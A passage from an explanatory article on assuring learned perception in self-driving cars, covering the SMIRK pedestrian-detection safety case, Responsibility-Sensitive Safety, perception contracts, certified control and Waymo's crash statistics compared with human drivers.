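| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but whether it meets the one on repeated misses depends on which limit applies. The written requirement allows repeated misses in at most 1% of sequences, but Borg and colleagues use a limit of 3% when they report the results. The measured rate is between the two.

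The OOD check rejected every cube and pyramid, but it also added 2,762 missed pedestrians, all within 50 metres. In the published breakdown, 2,546 of these were the construction worker, 203 the child and 13 the woman. About a third of the 87,000 pedestrian images at this range should show the worker, so SMIRK missed him in roughly 9% of them. The average miss rate of 3.2% meets the 7% limit, but the rate for the worker doesn't. The likely reason is his clothing, since the three figures used for training wore casual or business clothes. Borg and colleagues treat children as the most difficult group, yet SMIRK missed the child in only 0.8% of images at this range.

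Partly visible pedestrians at the edge of the image were also difficult. The detector found 84% of them on its own and 78% with the OOD check. Whether pedestrians ran or walked made little difference.

Borg and colleagues also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a simple shape. They chose the 25 from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of values, such as a child and a fast car, occurred at least once. SMIRK never braked for a shape. It braked for the pedestrian at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios, but two still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its original speed of 58 km/h.

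All these results come from the simulator. Its catalogue of figures also defines which pedestrians belong to the operational design domain, so the engineers could test SMIRK on nearly every kind of pedestrian it would meet. On a real road, results from three figures would be very weak evidence about people with other clothes or body shapes, however many images of those figures were tested. Borg and colleagues point out that almost nothing appears in a scene unless they put it there, so SMIRK has never had to distinguish a pedestrian from a deer or a road sign.

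### From missed images to collisions

A miss rate of 3.2% does not measure how often the car will hit someone. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) explains that, for a car driving at 30 km/h, ordinary metrics count missing a pedestrian 500 metres away the same as missing one directly in front of it.

For a car like SMIRK's, the effect of a missed detection depends on how far away the pedestrian is. At 70 km/h, the car is 78 metres from a stationary pedestrian when the time to collision is four seconds. If it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 24 metres to stop. At ten images per second, it travels about 1.9 metres between images, so from 78 metres away it can miss the pedestrian in 27 consecutive images and still stop in time. But if the pedestrian first appears 24 metres ahead, missing them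 in one image means hitting them at about 20 km/h, and missing them in five means hitting them at about 45 km/h.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, argue that earlier safety cases lacked this connection between the detector's errors and the vehicle's crashes. They define a hazardous misperception pattern as a driving scenario together with the sequences of errors that could cause a crash in it. If the patterns don't overlap, the rate of crashes caused by perception errors is the sum, over all patterns, of

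how often the scenario occurs × probability of the errors in that scenario × probability that they lead to a crash

plus a remainder for patterns that nobody has identified. They then divide the middle factor according to conditions that affect perception, such as rain or the colour of an object.

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car once every 10,000 km, and 1% of these pedestrians wear unusual clothing. The detector misses 5% of those in unusual clothing for too long, but only one in 100,000 of the others, and half of these long misses lead to a crash. The car then has one crash about every 39 million km, and 98% of these crashes involve pedestrians in unusual clothing. Improving the detector's average accuracy on ordinary clothing would hardly reduce the risk.

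To find the probability of a long miss, engineers also need to know how errors in successive images are related. A detector that missed 3% of images independently would almost never miss 27 in a row, but one that missed the same 3% of pedestrians in every image would miss those pedestrians for too long. Salay and colleagues give rain as a possible cause of independent errors and a reflective car as a cause of persistent ones. SMIRK's rule of ignoring an object after one rejection makes errors persistent. If the OOD check wrongly rejects a pedestrian at 78 metres, the car cannot use the next 27 images to correct the mistake.

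The remainder is harder to estimate. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6%. They acknowledge that this assumes human drivers' crashes are a good guide to those of automated cars. An automated car might crash in situations that human drivers handle easily, and such crashes would be missing from the list.

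### Guarantees for each condition

Dividing the tests by condition also gives some protection against distribution shift. Suppose a detector's error rate is at most 1% in clear weather, 3% in rain and 6% at night. Its overall error rate is a weighted average of its rates in the three conditions, so it is at most 6% for any mix of them. If engineers know that 70% of driving is in clear weather, 20% in rain and 10% at night, they can lower the bound to 1.9%.

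This guarantee assumes that the error rate within each condition does not rise above its bound. The rain in a new town, for example, must be no harder for the detector than the rain in the tests. Conditions that the tests omitted also have no bound. If the tests omitted snow and 10% of driving is in snow, the detector could be wrong every time it snows, and the bound on the overall error rate rises from 6% to 15.4%.

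SMIRK's construction worker shows why the choice of conditions matters. Dividing the test results only by weather and distance would average his miss rate with those of the other figures. But near roadworks, most pedestrians may be construction workers, so the miss rate there could be close to 9%.

Adding more conditions quickly becomes expensive. Suppose engineers consider weather, light and road type, with five levels each. This makes 125 combinations. To bound the error rate in every combination to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence that all 125 bounds hold, they divide the permitted 5% failure probability by 125. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

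n = ln(125/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 39,000 images per combination

or 4.9 million in all. A fourth factor with five levels would raise the total to about 29 million. The images must also be independent, and some combinations, such as fog at sunrise on a mountain road, are hard to find at all.

No list of conditions can include everything that might affect a detector. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is practically impossible to identify every relevant property of the open road, and that these properties also change. Electric scooters, for example, appeared on the roads after engineers had collected many of the datasets used to train detectors. A detector trained on those datasets would usually classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian, although the rider moves much faster.

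### Updating the estimates in use

Some of the evidence for each condition can come from operation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and keep a separate estimate of the failure rate in each. Engineers can run the detector in shadow mode, where its output has no effect on the car, and count each output as a success or a failure. With the usual settings and no prior information about the detector, the estimate for a situation is

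failure rate ≈ (failures + 1) / (trials + 2), with uncertainty 2 / (trials + 2)

With no trials, the estimated failure rate is 50% and the uncertainty is 100%, because nothing is known yet. After 98 trials without a failure, the estimated rate is 1% and the uncertainty is 2%. These figures are estimates, not upper bounds like Hoeffding's. To estimate the overall failure rate, the method weights each situation's rate by how often engineers expect that situation to occur.

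The car may be unable to identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns a probability of 70% to rain and 30% to dry weather, a failure counts as 0.7 of a failure in rain and 0.3 of a failure in dry weather. Herd and colleagues tested the method in a synthetic case and on YOLOv12, a recent detector, using a public set of driving images. They report that it revealed weaknesses in particular situations, and gaps in the data, that did not show in a single overall failure rate.

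The method assumes that the failure rate within a situation stays roughly constant. Suppose a detector has failed in 100 of 10,000 trials in rain, and a change in street lighting then raises its failure rate in rain from 1% to 10%. After 1,000 more trials, the estimate is only 1.8%, because the old data outweigh the new. Engineers must also know whether each output was right, which is difficult when neither a person nor another sensor has checked the scene.

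Engineers can also use recorded data to define the operational design domain itself. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded set of conditions, such as a speed and a level of visibility, as a point. They give a new set of conditions a score between 0 and 1 for its closeness to each point, then combine these scores:

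total score = 1 − (1 − score₁) × (1 − score₂) × …

Two nearby points with scores of 0.5 and 0.4, for example, give a combined score of 0.7. The new conditions belong to the domain if the combined score exceeds a threshold, which Christensen and colleagues set by conformal prediction on further recordings. If engineers also have examples of conditions that must stay outside the domain, the method shrinks the influence of points near those examples until the examples fall outside it.

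This method can capture combinations of conditions that a table of separate limits would miss. If the recordings include dry roads at up to 70 km/h but wet roads only at up to 50 km/h, a table would allow driving on a wet road at 70 km/h, but this method can exclude it. Christensen and colleagues tested it on synthetic data and an aviation example. However, it uses only the recorded quantities, and a high score means only that similar conditions occurred in the data. The detector may still have been inaccurate in them.

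### What the road-vehicle standards require

The main standard for hazards of this kind is ISO 21448 (SOTIF). It covers dangers that arise without any part having failed, such as when a working detector misses a pedestrian. The standard divides scenarios into known and unknown. According to Abrecht and colleagues, it requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to monitor vehicles in use to check their estimate of that risk and find new risks. Borg and colleagues note that the standard leaves developers to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

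ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It covers the training data as well as the model, and calls for an assurance argument and safety measures that continue during operation. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle. The developer must consider what happens when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain, and must use problems found in operation to correct the safety case. UL 4600 does not set a maximum crash rate or a minimum detector accuracy.

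These standards therefore require an argument that the risk from unforeseen conditions is small enough, and a process for discovering those conditions, but not proof that a detector will work in them. The argument was easy to make for SMIRK because its developers controlled everything in the simulator. But a manufacturer of real cars has to estimate the risk from scenarios missing from its data.

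### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe may look for supporting evidence and overlook signs of danger. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticized safety cases for this in 2011 and recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. One example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

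SMIRK's safety case also contains oversights that favour its conclusion. The limit on repeated misses is looser in the results than in the requirements, and the average miss rate obscures the result for the construction worker. These may be simple mistakes, but people who expect a system to pass are less likely to notice them. The project did take precautions, such as giving the final verification to engineers who had not developed the model.

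One reply is that the method can include a deliberate search for objections. Salay and colleagues describe a safety case template by Bloomfield and others in which engineers list "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false. For SMIRK, a defeater might be that the OOD check rejects people in unusual clothing. The engineers would then have to examine each figure's results before accepting the claim. This works only for objections that someone thinks of, so it helps to have people outside the project look for them.

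Salay and colleagues follow the computer scientist John Rushby's suggestion that every step in the argument above the evidence should be a logical or mathematical deduction, so that engineers use judgement only when they assess the evidence. This makes it harder to hide a weak step in persuasive prose, but the engineers can still choose favourable evidence or leave out a scenario.

Defenders of safety cases can also say that the Nimrod's was badly prepared and that this doesn't make the method wrong. Haddon-Cave did not recommend abandoning safety cases, but wanted them to be shorter and easier to understand, and proposed calling them "risk cases". Publication helps too, because outsiders can find the problems with SMIRK's repeated misses and its construction worker in the results Borg and colleagues released. But few companies are likely to publish as much about a commercial product. Even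 for this research system, the industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project removed most of the information about who had contributed what.

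## Safety proofs that assume a bound on perception error

A safety case always relies partly on judgement, but engineers can replace judgement with proof in some of its steps. A car's motion follows from mechanics, so they can prove that it will not run into the car ahead, provided the error in its perceived distance to that car stays within a known bound. The proof doesn't have to deal with images, but the bound is hard to justify.

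### A formula for the following distance

The best-known model of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin by ruling out absolute safety, because a car surrounded by other cars on a busy motorway cannot stop one of them from swerving into it. The goal of RSS is therefore weaker: the car must never cause an accident for which it is to blame. RSS defines blame through duties, such as leaving enough distance to stop if the car ahead brakes suddenly.

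The required distance follows from comparing two stopping distances in the worst case. The front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car keeps accelerating for its whole response time and only then brakes. To avoid a collision, the gap must be at least

v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's acceleration during that time, b is the braking that the rear car can be relied on to achieve, and B is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

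Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it brakes, then covers another 55.1 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 40.4 metres.

The 2017 paper uses a single braking limit for both cars, while later versions of RSS give each car its own. With 8 m/s² for both, the required gap would be only about 13 metres, so the result depends heavily on the constants. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these constants.

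The car may drive as it likes while the gap is large enough, and must brake within its response time once the gap becomes too small. If it always follows this rule, it never hits the car in front. RSS has similar rules for changing lanes, right of way, and places where a parked van might hide a child.

All this assumes that the car measures the gap correctly. A sensor that overstates distances by 10% reports 40.4 metres when the true gap is 36.7 metres, and the car accepts the gap as safe. If the worst case then occurs, the car hits the one in front at about 20 km/h. An error in speed has a similar effect. If the front car is moving at 18 m/s and the sensor reports 20, the required gap is 45.1 metres, but the car keeps only 40.4. If a detector misses the front car, the car behind never applies the rule.

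Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues offer a full guarantee for planning, but only a probability for sensing. Their target is one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers. Testing for this directly would take about a billion hours of data, which they propose to reduce to about 100,000 by combining several sensing systems. If two systems each fail in one hour out of 32,000 and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the zero-failure rule, it takes about 95,000 hours to show that each system is that reliable.

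Independence is as hard to justify here as it was for the runway detector and its monitors. Suppose one hour in 1,000 brings heavy spray, and each system fails in 1% of those hours. Both can pass their own tests, yet they fail together once in ten million hours, which is a hundred times the target rate.

### Does a proof in a simplified model carry over to roads?

Users of LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, debated RSS in September 2024. In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* (2024), David Manheim used it to defend "Guaranteed Safe AI", a research programme that seeks formal proofs about AI systems relative to a model of the world. Critics had objected that such proofs are useless for systems that operate in the physical world and among people. Manheim claimed only that self-driving cars are a counterexample, not that proofs could make AI safe in general.

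In his plan, the car's computer runs a small operating-system core that engineers have formally verified, which rules out certain software faults. Engineers estimate how often sensors fail, as they do for other hardware. A neural network may do the driving, but a simpler program that engineers have proved correct blocks any action that would break the RSS rules. In the original post, Manheim concluded that if other road users follow the law, cars built this way will have accidents only when their sensors are wrong.

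Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, called this a misrepresentation of RSS. He objected that a road might be more slippery than the car assumes, that the software might misread the layout of a junction even when every sensor works, and that pedestrians don't follow RSS. He accepted that the paper contains valid proofs, but only about an extremely simplified world. He thought the post had ignored the question that mattered, which was whether the proofs carry over to real roads.

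If rain makes the road slippery and halves the braking of both cars, the gap required by the formula rises from 40.4 to 70.5 metres. A car that still uses the dry-road constants keeps a gap about 30 metres too short, so it can crash even though the proof is valid.

Manheim changed "have accidents" to "cause accidents" and added exceptions, such as for pedestrians who jump out in front of the car. He replied that the paper does cover pedestrians, since it requires cars to yield to them in residential streets and to brake for those who entered the road at a safe distance. He also argued that nobody can guarantee that no harm will occur around a car, and that the most one can ask of a car, as of a human driver, is to behave responsibly. Another commenter doubted that the distinction between having and causing an accident is so clear. If a car skids on ice, the cause may be the weather, the city's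 failure to salt the road, or the car going too fast for the conditions.

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, raised the objection most relevant to perception. He wrote that Manheim was following standard safety engineering, which works well for known hazards and for parts with known failure rates. A perception system also has to detect its own uncertainty, so that the car can drive cautiously. Dietterich considers this a solved problem for inputs like those in training. For unfamiliar inputs, the system needs an internal representation that separates them from familiar ones, and he believes nobody can guarantee that it has one. Prediction has the same problem, because toddlers, kangaroos and riders of newly invented vehicles all move differently. He concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because the proof would require perfect knowledge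 of the gaps in the system's knowledge.

Manheim agreed with this in general but denied that it affects his narrow claim. He compared it to secure software, where a proof that a program has no exploitable bugs is worth having even though it won't stop someone from tricking an employee into revealing a password. Dietterich then suggested speaking of "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim liked the idea and added "[Modulo Assumptions]" to the title.

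By the end, the two disagreed about little, but Manheim's plan still has a gap. He derives a low probability of overlooking a car or a person from sensor failure rates, which cover only hardware. A camera can work perfectly while the network that reads its images mistakes a person for a post, and, as the impossibility results show, engineers cannot determine the network's error rate in a new town from tests elsewhere. Another sceptic expected a program that blocks unsafe actions either to restrict the car so much that it drives badly or to let through actions that nobody can prove safe. Manheim replied that right-of-way rules are simple if the car correctly detects which rule applies, but that detection also depends on the network's accuracy.

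### Perception contracts

A perception contract sets a limit on the error in the perceived position for each true position, and this limit is usually larger at some positions than at others. Engineers can test the detector against these limits. They also have to show that the controller can handle every error within them.

In an invented example, an aircraft is x metres to the side of the runway's centreline, and at every step the controller moves the aircraft back by half the perceived offset. With perfect perception, the offset halves each time. If the perceived offset is wrong by e metres, the new offset is at most |x|/2 + |e|/2. Suppose the aircraft may be up to 10 metres off now and must be within 8 metres of the centreline at the next step. An aircraft that is 10 metres off can then tolerate an error of 6 metres, while one on the centreline can tolerate 16.

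The engineers next measure the detector's errors at many offsets and in many kinds of light. If the largest error in ordinary daylight is 4 metres, the system is safe in those conditions. If the largest error in low sun is 9 metres, an aircraft near the edge may leave the permitted region, so the operational design domain has to exclude low sun. Engineers could also admit only aircraft that start within 6 metres of the centreline, because 3 + 4.5 is less than 8.

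*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a contract through two conditions. Conformance means that in every state and environment considered, the perceived value lies within the set that the contract gives for that state. Correctness means that the whole system stays safe whichever values from these sets perception returns. If both hold, and the states considered include all those the system can reach, the real system is safe. The proof uses only the contract, so the network can be arbitrarily complex.

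Some researchers derive the tolerable errors from the safety requirement alone, without looking at the perception system. Li and colleagues instead start from its measured errors and check whether the controller can tolerate them. For a landing system, their algorithm works like this:

1. Choose aircraft positions and lighting conditions at random, run the perception system on the images, and fit a contract. For each true position, it gives a typical perceived position and a radius around it large enough for a chosen share of the samples.
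2. Calculate every position the aircraft could reach if perception returned any value within the contract.
3. If these positions always lie within the permitted region, stop. The contract is correct for the remaining lighting conditions.
4. If at some moment they all lie outside it, report the starting positions and lighting as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, split the starting positions into smaller groups, remove lighting conditions in which the errors are large, and begin again.

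Li and colleagues prove that the search always ends with either a contract or a counterexample. They assume, among other things, that the contract converges to the detector's actual behaviour as the range of environments shrinks.

### Landing an aircraft and racing a drone

The main case study is an aircraft that lands by camera. A neural network finds particular points on the runway, and a geometric calculation uses them to work out the aircraft's position. The approach begins 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres. The perception software was real, but the flights took place in a simulator where two conditions could vary, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

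After twelve rounds, the algorithm found a set of lighting conditions with a correct contract. Dim light was mostly unsafe, but at some sun angles sunlight compensated for the dimness. At the same angles in nearly normal light, glare washed out the runway and the network could not find the runway's points. Separate limits on brightness and sun angle could not describe this set without excluding many safe combinations.

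The search distinguished good conditions from bad ones quite well. The aircraft stayed within the permitted region in all 30 simulated landings under the accepted conditions, but left it in eight of ten landings under the rejected conditions. For another group of starting positions, the algorithm reported a counterexample, and all 30 test landings from those positions violated the requirement.

The guarantee for the accepted conditions falls short of a proof, because the theorem requires every perceived position to lie within the contract and Li and colleagues aimed for only 90% of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, showing this to within one percentage point at 99.9% confidence takes about 34,500 samples. They used 40,000, of which 92.4% lay within the contract. The stated confidence is not exact, because the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples, but this probably makes little difference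 with so many samples and a simple contract.

The share within the contract was higher in the 30 landings, at 98.6%. Each landing had about 1,000 perceived positions, so on average about 14 per landing fell outside the contract, and in one landing the aircraft left the region calculated as reachable. None of the landings was unsafe, presumably because the next image corrected isolated errors before they did much harm. The proof doesn't cover errors outside the contract, and without the proof the evidence is 30 successful landings, which by the zero-failure rule show a failure rate below about 10%.

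For the theorem to cover 99.9% of landings, at most about one perceived position in a million could lie outside the contract. Showing that would take around three million independent samples without a violation. Engineers could meet this limit more easily by widening the contract, but the controller would then have to tolerate larger errors, and fewer lighting conditions would pass.

In the second, harder case study, a small drone flew through gates in a realistic simulation of the team's laboratory, with varying fog and brightness. Its perception was so sensitive to these conditions that the researchers aimed for only 70% of perceived positions to fall within the contract. After 23 rounds, the accepted conditions were those close to clear air and full light. The drone completed all 20 test flights under these conditions, but violated the requirement in 19 of 20 flights outside them.

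Li and colleagues state that the method makes sense only if the distribution they sampled from stays the same in deployment. The contract covers changes in the conditions they varied, which is more than an ordinary test covers. But if the runway has fresh tyre marks or a different surface, the errors may exceed what the contract permits, even in light that the algorithm accepted, and the method would not detect this. Li and colleagues also suggest using contracts in a runtime monitor, but looking up the permitted error requires the true position, which is unknown in flight.

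*Quanta Magazine* (January 2024) reported that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing these guarantees on a drone that lands on an aircraft carrier. Many more conditions than brightness and sun angle matter when landing on a ship at sea, so choosing which ones to vary would be a large part of the work.

### Acting on the worst position that fits the reading

The contract gives the detector's possible reports for each true distance. Because the true position is unknown, *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) inverts the contract to find which true distances could have produced the detector's report. The car then acts as if the most dangerous of these were true.

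Suppose the contract allows the sensor in the RSS example errors of up to 10% in either direction. A reading of 40.4 metres could then come from any true gap between 36.7 and 44.9 metres. The car assumes 36.7 metres, which is too close, and brakes. It accepts the gap only when the reading is at least 44.4 metres, so the correction requires four metres of extra distance.

Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe under three assumptions: the true state is always among those the car considers possible, the controller is safe with perfect perception, and the states can be ranked by risk so that any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The third assumption is plausible for distance, since braking for a car 36 metres ahead is also safe if that car is really 44 metres ahead (leaving aside traffic from behind). It is less clear for steering,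 because a car at the left edge of its lane needs to steer right, but the same movement could take it out of the lane if it is really near the right edge. Miao and colleagues tuned their measure of risk by trial to meet this assumption.

They tested the method on simulated cruise control, in which a car follows another and stays in its lane. The car used YOLOv8n, a small object detector, and LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings. Six kinds of weather, three road shapes and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but with the two networks only the nine in clear weather were. In the other 45, which had fog and rain, the car left its lane or hit the car in front. The team deliberately chose bad weather, so these figures don't indicate how often such systems fail on real roads.

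Another neural network, trained on 5,000 pairs of readings and true states, takes a reading and outputs a range of possible true states instead of a single one. With this correction, the car drove safely in 33 of the 45 scenarios that had been unsafe (73%) and remained safe in the nine that had already been safe. In the 33 scenarios that became safe, it took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so it did not become safe just by driving very slowly.

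Results differed a lot between the controllers, although the perception system and its correction were the same:

| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios | Made safe by correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

In the 12 remaining failures, the true state was at some point outside the network's predicted range, which violates the theorem's main assumption. But the true state was also outside the range in 8.8% of cases in the test data, so the assumption was probably violated in many of the successful runs too. The theorem doesn't cover those runs either, so it can't explain why they succeeded. Some controllers seem to recover from a brief violation more easily than others.

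The correction also depends on a second learned model, which, like the first, is vulnerable to distribution shift. Miao and colleagues collected its training data while a safe controller drove the car, so positions near the lane's edge, where the correction matters most, may have been rare. If the road differs from the training data, the network may output a narrow range that excludes the true state, and the car will treat the most dangerous state in that range as the worst case. A conformal margin like the walking robot's would make the range more reliable, but only for roads like those used to calibrate it.

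### Checking evidence instead of trusting the detector

In 2021, Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues proposed a different approach called certified control. The car may use any network to interpret its surroundings, but before acting on the interpretation, it must supply evidence for it, which a small, separate program checks. If the evidence is insufficient, the car falls back on a safe action such as braking.

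The idea relies on the fact that an answer is often much easier to check than to find. It takes a complicated program to find the prime factors of a large number, but anyone can check them by multiplying. Likewise, a network may need millions of parameters to interpret a street scene, while a short program can check whether particular lidar measurements show that the lane ahead is clear. Engineers can formally verify a program that short, as Jackson and colleagues did for a lidar checker.

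Suppose the car reports that its lane is clear for 40.4 metres and supplies, as evidence, lidar points that all lie beyond that distance. The checker confirms that the beams to these points cover the full width of the lane, up to a height of 1.5 metres, with gaps of at most 10 centimetres where they cross the 40.4-metre line. A lane 3.5 metres wide requires about 600 points. Beams spread out from the sensor, so the gaps are smaller closer to the car. Any solid object at least 10 centimetres wide and high would therefore have blocked a beam.

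The car's software selects which points to submit, but it cannot hide an obstacle by leaving points out. If it omits the points on a pedestrian, it has no distant points to replace them, and the checker finds a gap. It can omit reflections from single snowflakes if enough other beams passed between them. A simple rule that stopped the car for every nearby reflection would make it useless in snow. Here, the complicated software can work out which reflections matter without anyone having to trust it.

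This guarantee doesn't depend on the network's accuracy. If the network has never seen a wheelchair and reports an empty lane, the checker still rejects the report, because the wheelchair blocks the beams. The impossibility theorems don't apply, since they concern what one can infer from earlier data, and the checker uses a new measurement of the scene. The guarantee depends instead on assumptions about the lidar and the physics of its beams. A beam can pass through clean glass and return from a wall behind it, and the checker would then accept a lane blocked by a glass door.

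The method also works only for claims with a simple physical test. Distant lidar points can show that a lane is clear now, but they can't show that a traffic light is green or that a child on the pavement will stay there. For the child, the checker would again have to rely on an assumption about people, such as an RSS rule about how fast a pedestrian may enter the road.

### What each method has to trust

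All these methods assume that the brakes work, that the model of the vehicle's motion is adequate and that the engineers have specified the right requirement. They differ in what they assume about perception:

| Method | Assumption about perception | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| RSS | Positions and speeds are correct, or within an error that the margin allows for | The car keeps too small a gap without any warning |
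| Perception contract | Errors stay within the contract in every accepted condition | The system leaves the region that the proof declared safe, without any warning |
| Perception correction | The true state is always among those considered possible | The car prepares for the wrong worst case |
| Certified control | The sensor measures correctly, and the check is a valid test of the claim | The checker accepts false evidence |

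Suppose spray from a lorry makes a camera-based detector report a car 50 metres ahead when it is really 30 metres away. Under RSS alone, the following car does not brake. A contract that covers only clear air gives no assurance in spray, so the car depends on something else to detect the spray and hand over control. A correction trained on drier roads might give a range of 45 to 55 metres and also let the car continue. With certified control, the car ahead blocks the lidar beams, so the detector's software cannot supply evidence of 40.4 clear metres, and the following car brakes. The following car also brakes if the spray itself blocks too many beams, perhaps unnecessarily.

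Certified control therefore turns many perception errors into lost availability, which an operator can count from the first day of use. A violated contract goes unrecorded unless another sensor measures the true distance. But a car that brakes whenever spray blocks its lidar endangers the traffic behind it, so engineers would have to limit these false alarms before using the checker on a motorway.

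Engineers can also combine the methods. They can use RSS to calculate the distance that the lidar evidence has to cover. A contract for the lidar would be much easier to justify than one for a camera network, because the lidar's errors depend on fewer properties of the scene. Engineers would still have to find out which surfaces and weather conditions cause those errors.

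## Robotaxi fleets and the evidence from miles driven

The methods so far try to establish in advance how large a system's perception errors can be. Once a fleet is on the road, its operator can count crashes instead. The operator doesn't need to label images, because a crash is easy to recognise, or estimate how common rain or construction workers are, because the fleet meets them as often as they occur on its routes. A crash count also measures harm directly, whereas a missed detection may cause none. But road users bear the risk while the evidence accumulates, and evidence about the worst crashes accumulates slowly because they are so rare.

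### How many miles without a death?

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research institute RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. In the example that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* relates, human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, showing at 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse takes

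ln(1/0.05) / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death, or about 440 million kilometres. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need twelve and a half years. A single death on the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would typically take about 5 billion miles for the difference to show at this confidence.

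Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale. Commercial fleets have since grown large enough to cover the shorter of these distances. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, drove about 50 million miles without a human driver in the second quarter of 2026, or almost four million a week.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's September 2026 figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through the end of June, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

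The 95% reduction is based on only about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. If the true average for that distance were above 8.8 crashes, three or fewer would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and if it were below 0.6, three or more would occur less than 2.5% of the time. The reduction is therefore between about 85% and 99%, at 95% confidence, if the benchmark is exactly right.

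The previous edition, which covers 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, breaks down the injury crashes by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 340 | 13 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 139 | 73 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 81 | 6 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 56 | 9 | −84% |
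| Motorcycle | 38 | 6 | −84% |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, such as those in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind. The pedestrian figure is the most informative about learned perception, because a car that often failed to detect pedestrians in time could hardly achieve it. But the figure reflects the performance of the whole vehicle, and good braking or cautious driving may have compensated for some missed detections.

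### Where the human benchmark comes from

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, which raises the human rate for those crashes by almost half. Without this correction, the reduction would be 73% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes. The published confidence intervals cover chance variation in the counts, but not errors in the reporting estimate.

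The company did this analysis itself, using crash reports that every operator must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. It publishes the report numbers so that others can repeat the count. Kusano and others describe the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper on the first 56.7 million miles. They found no significant increase in any crash type.

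The best outside check is a study of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body of the US car insurers. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crash reports involving automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable driver would have reported only 22% of them to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that, on that basis, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure.

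In the IIHS results, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own injury figures also vary by city, from a 62% reduction in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Most of that variation comes from the human benchmark, which ranges from 2.0 to 7.3 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's rate stays between 0.6 and 0.9. The estimated safety benefit in each city therefore depends heavily on how well the benchmark describes human drivers there.

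### Objections to the comparison

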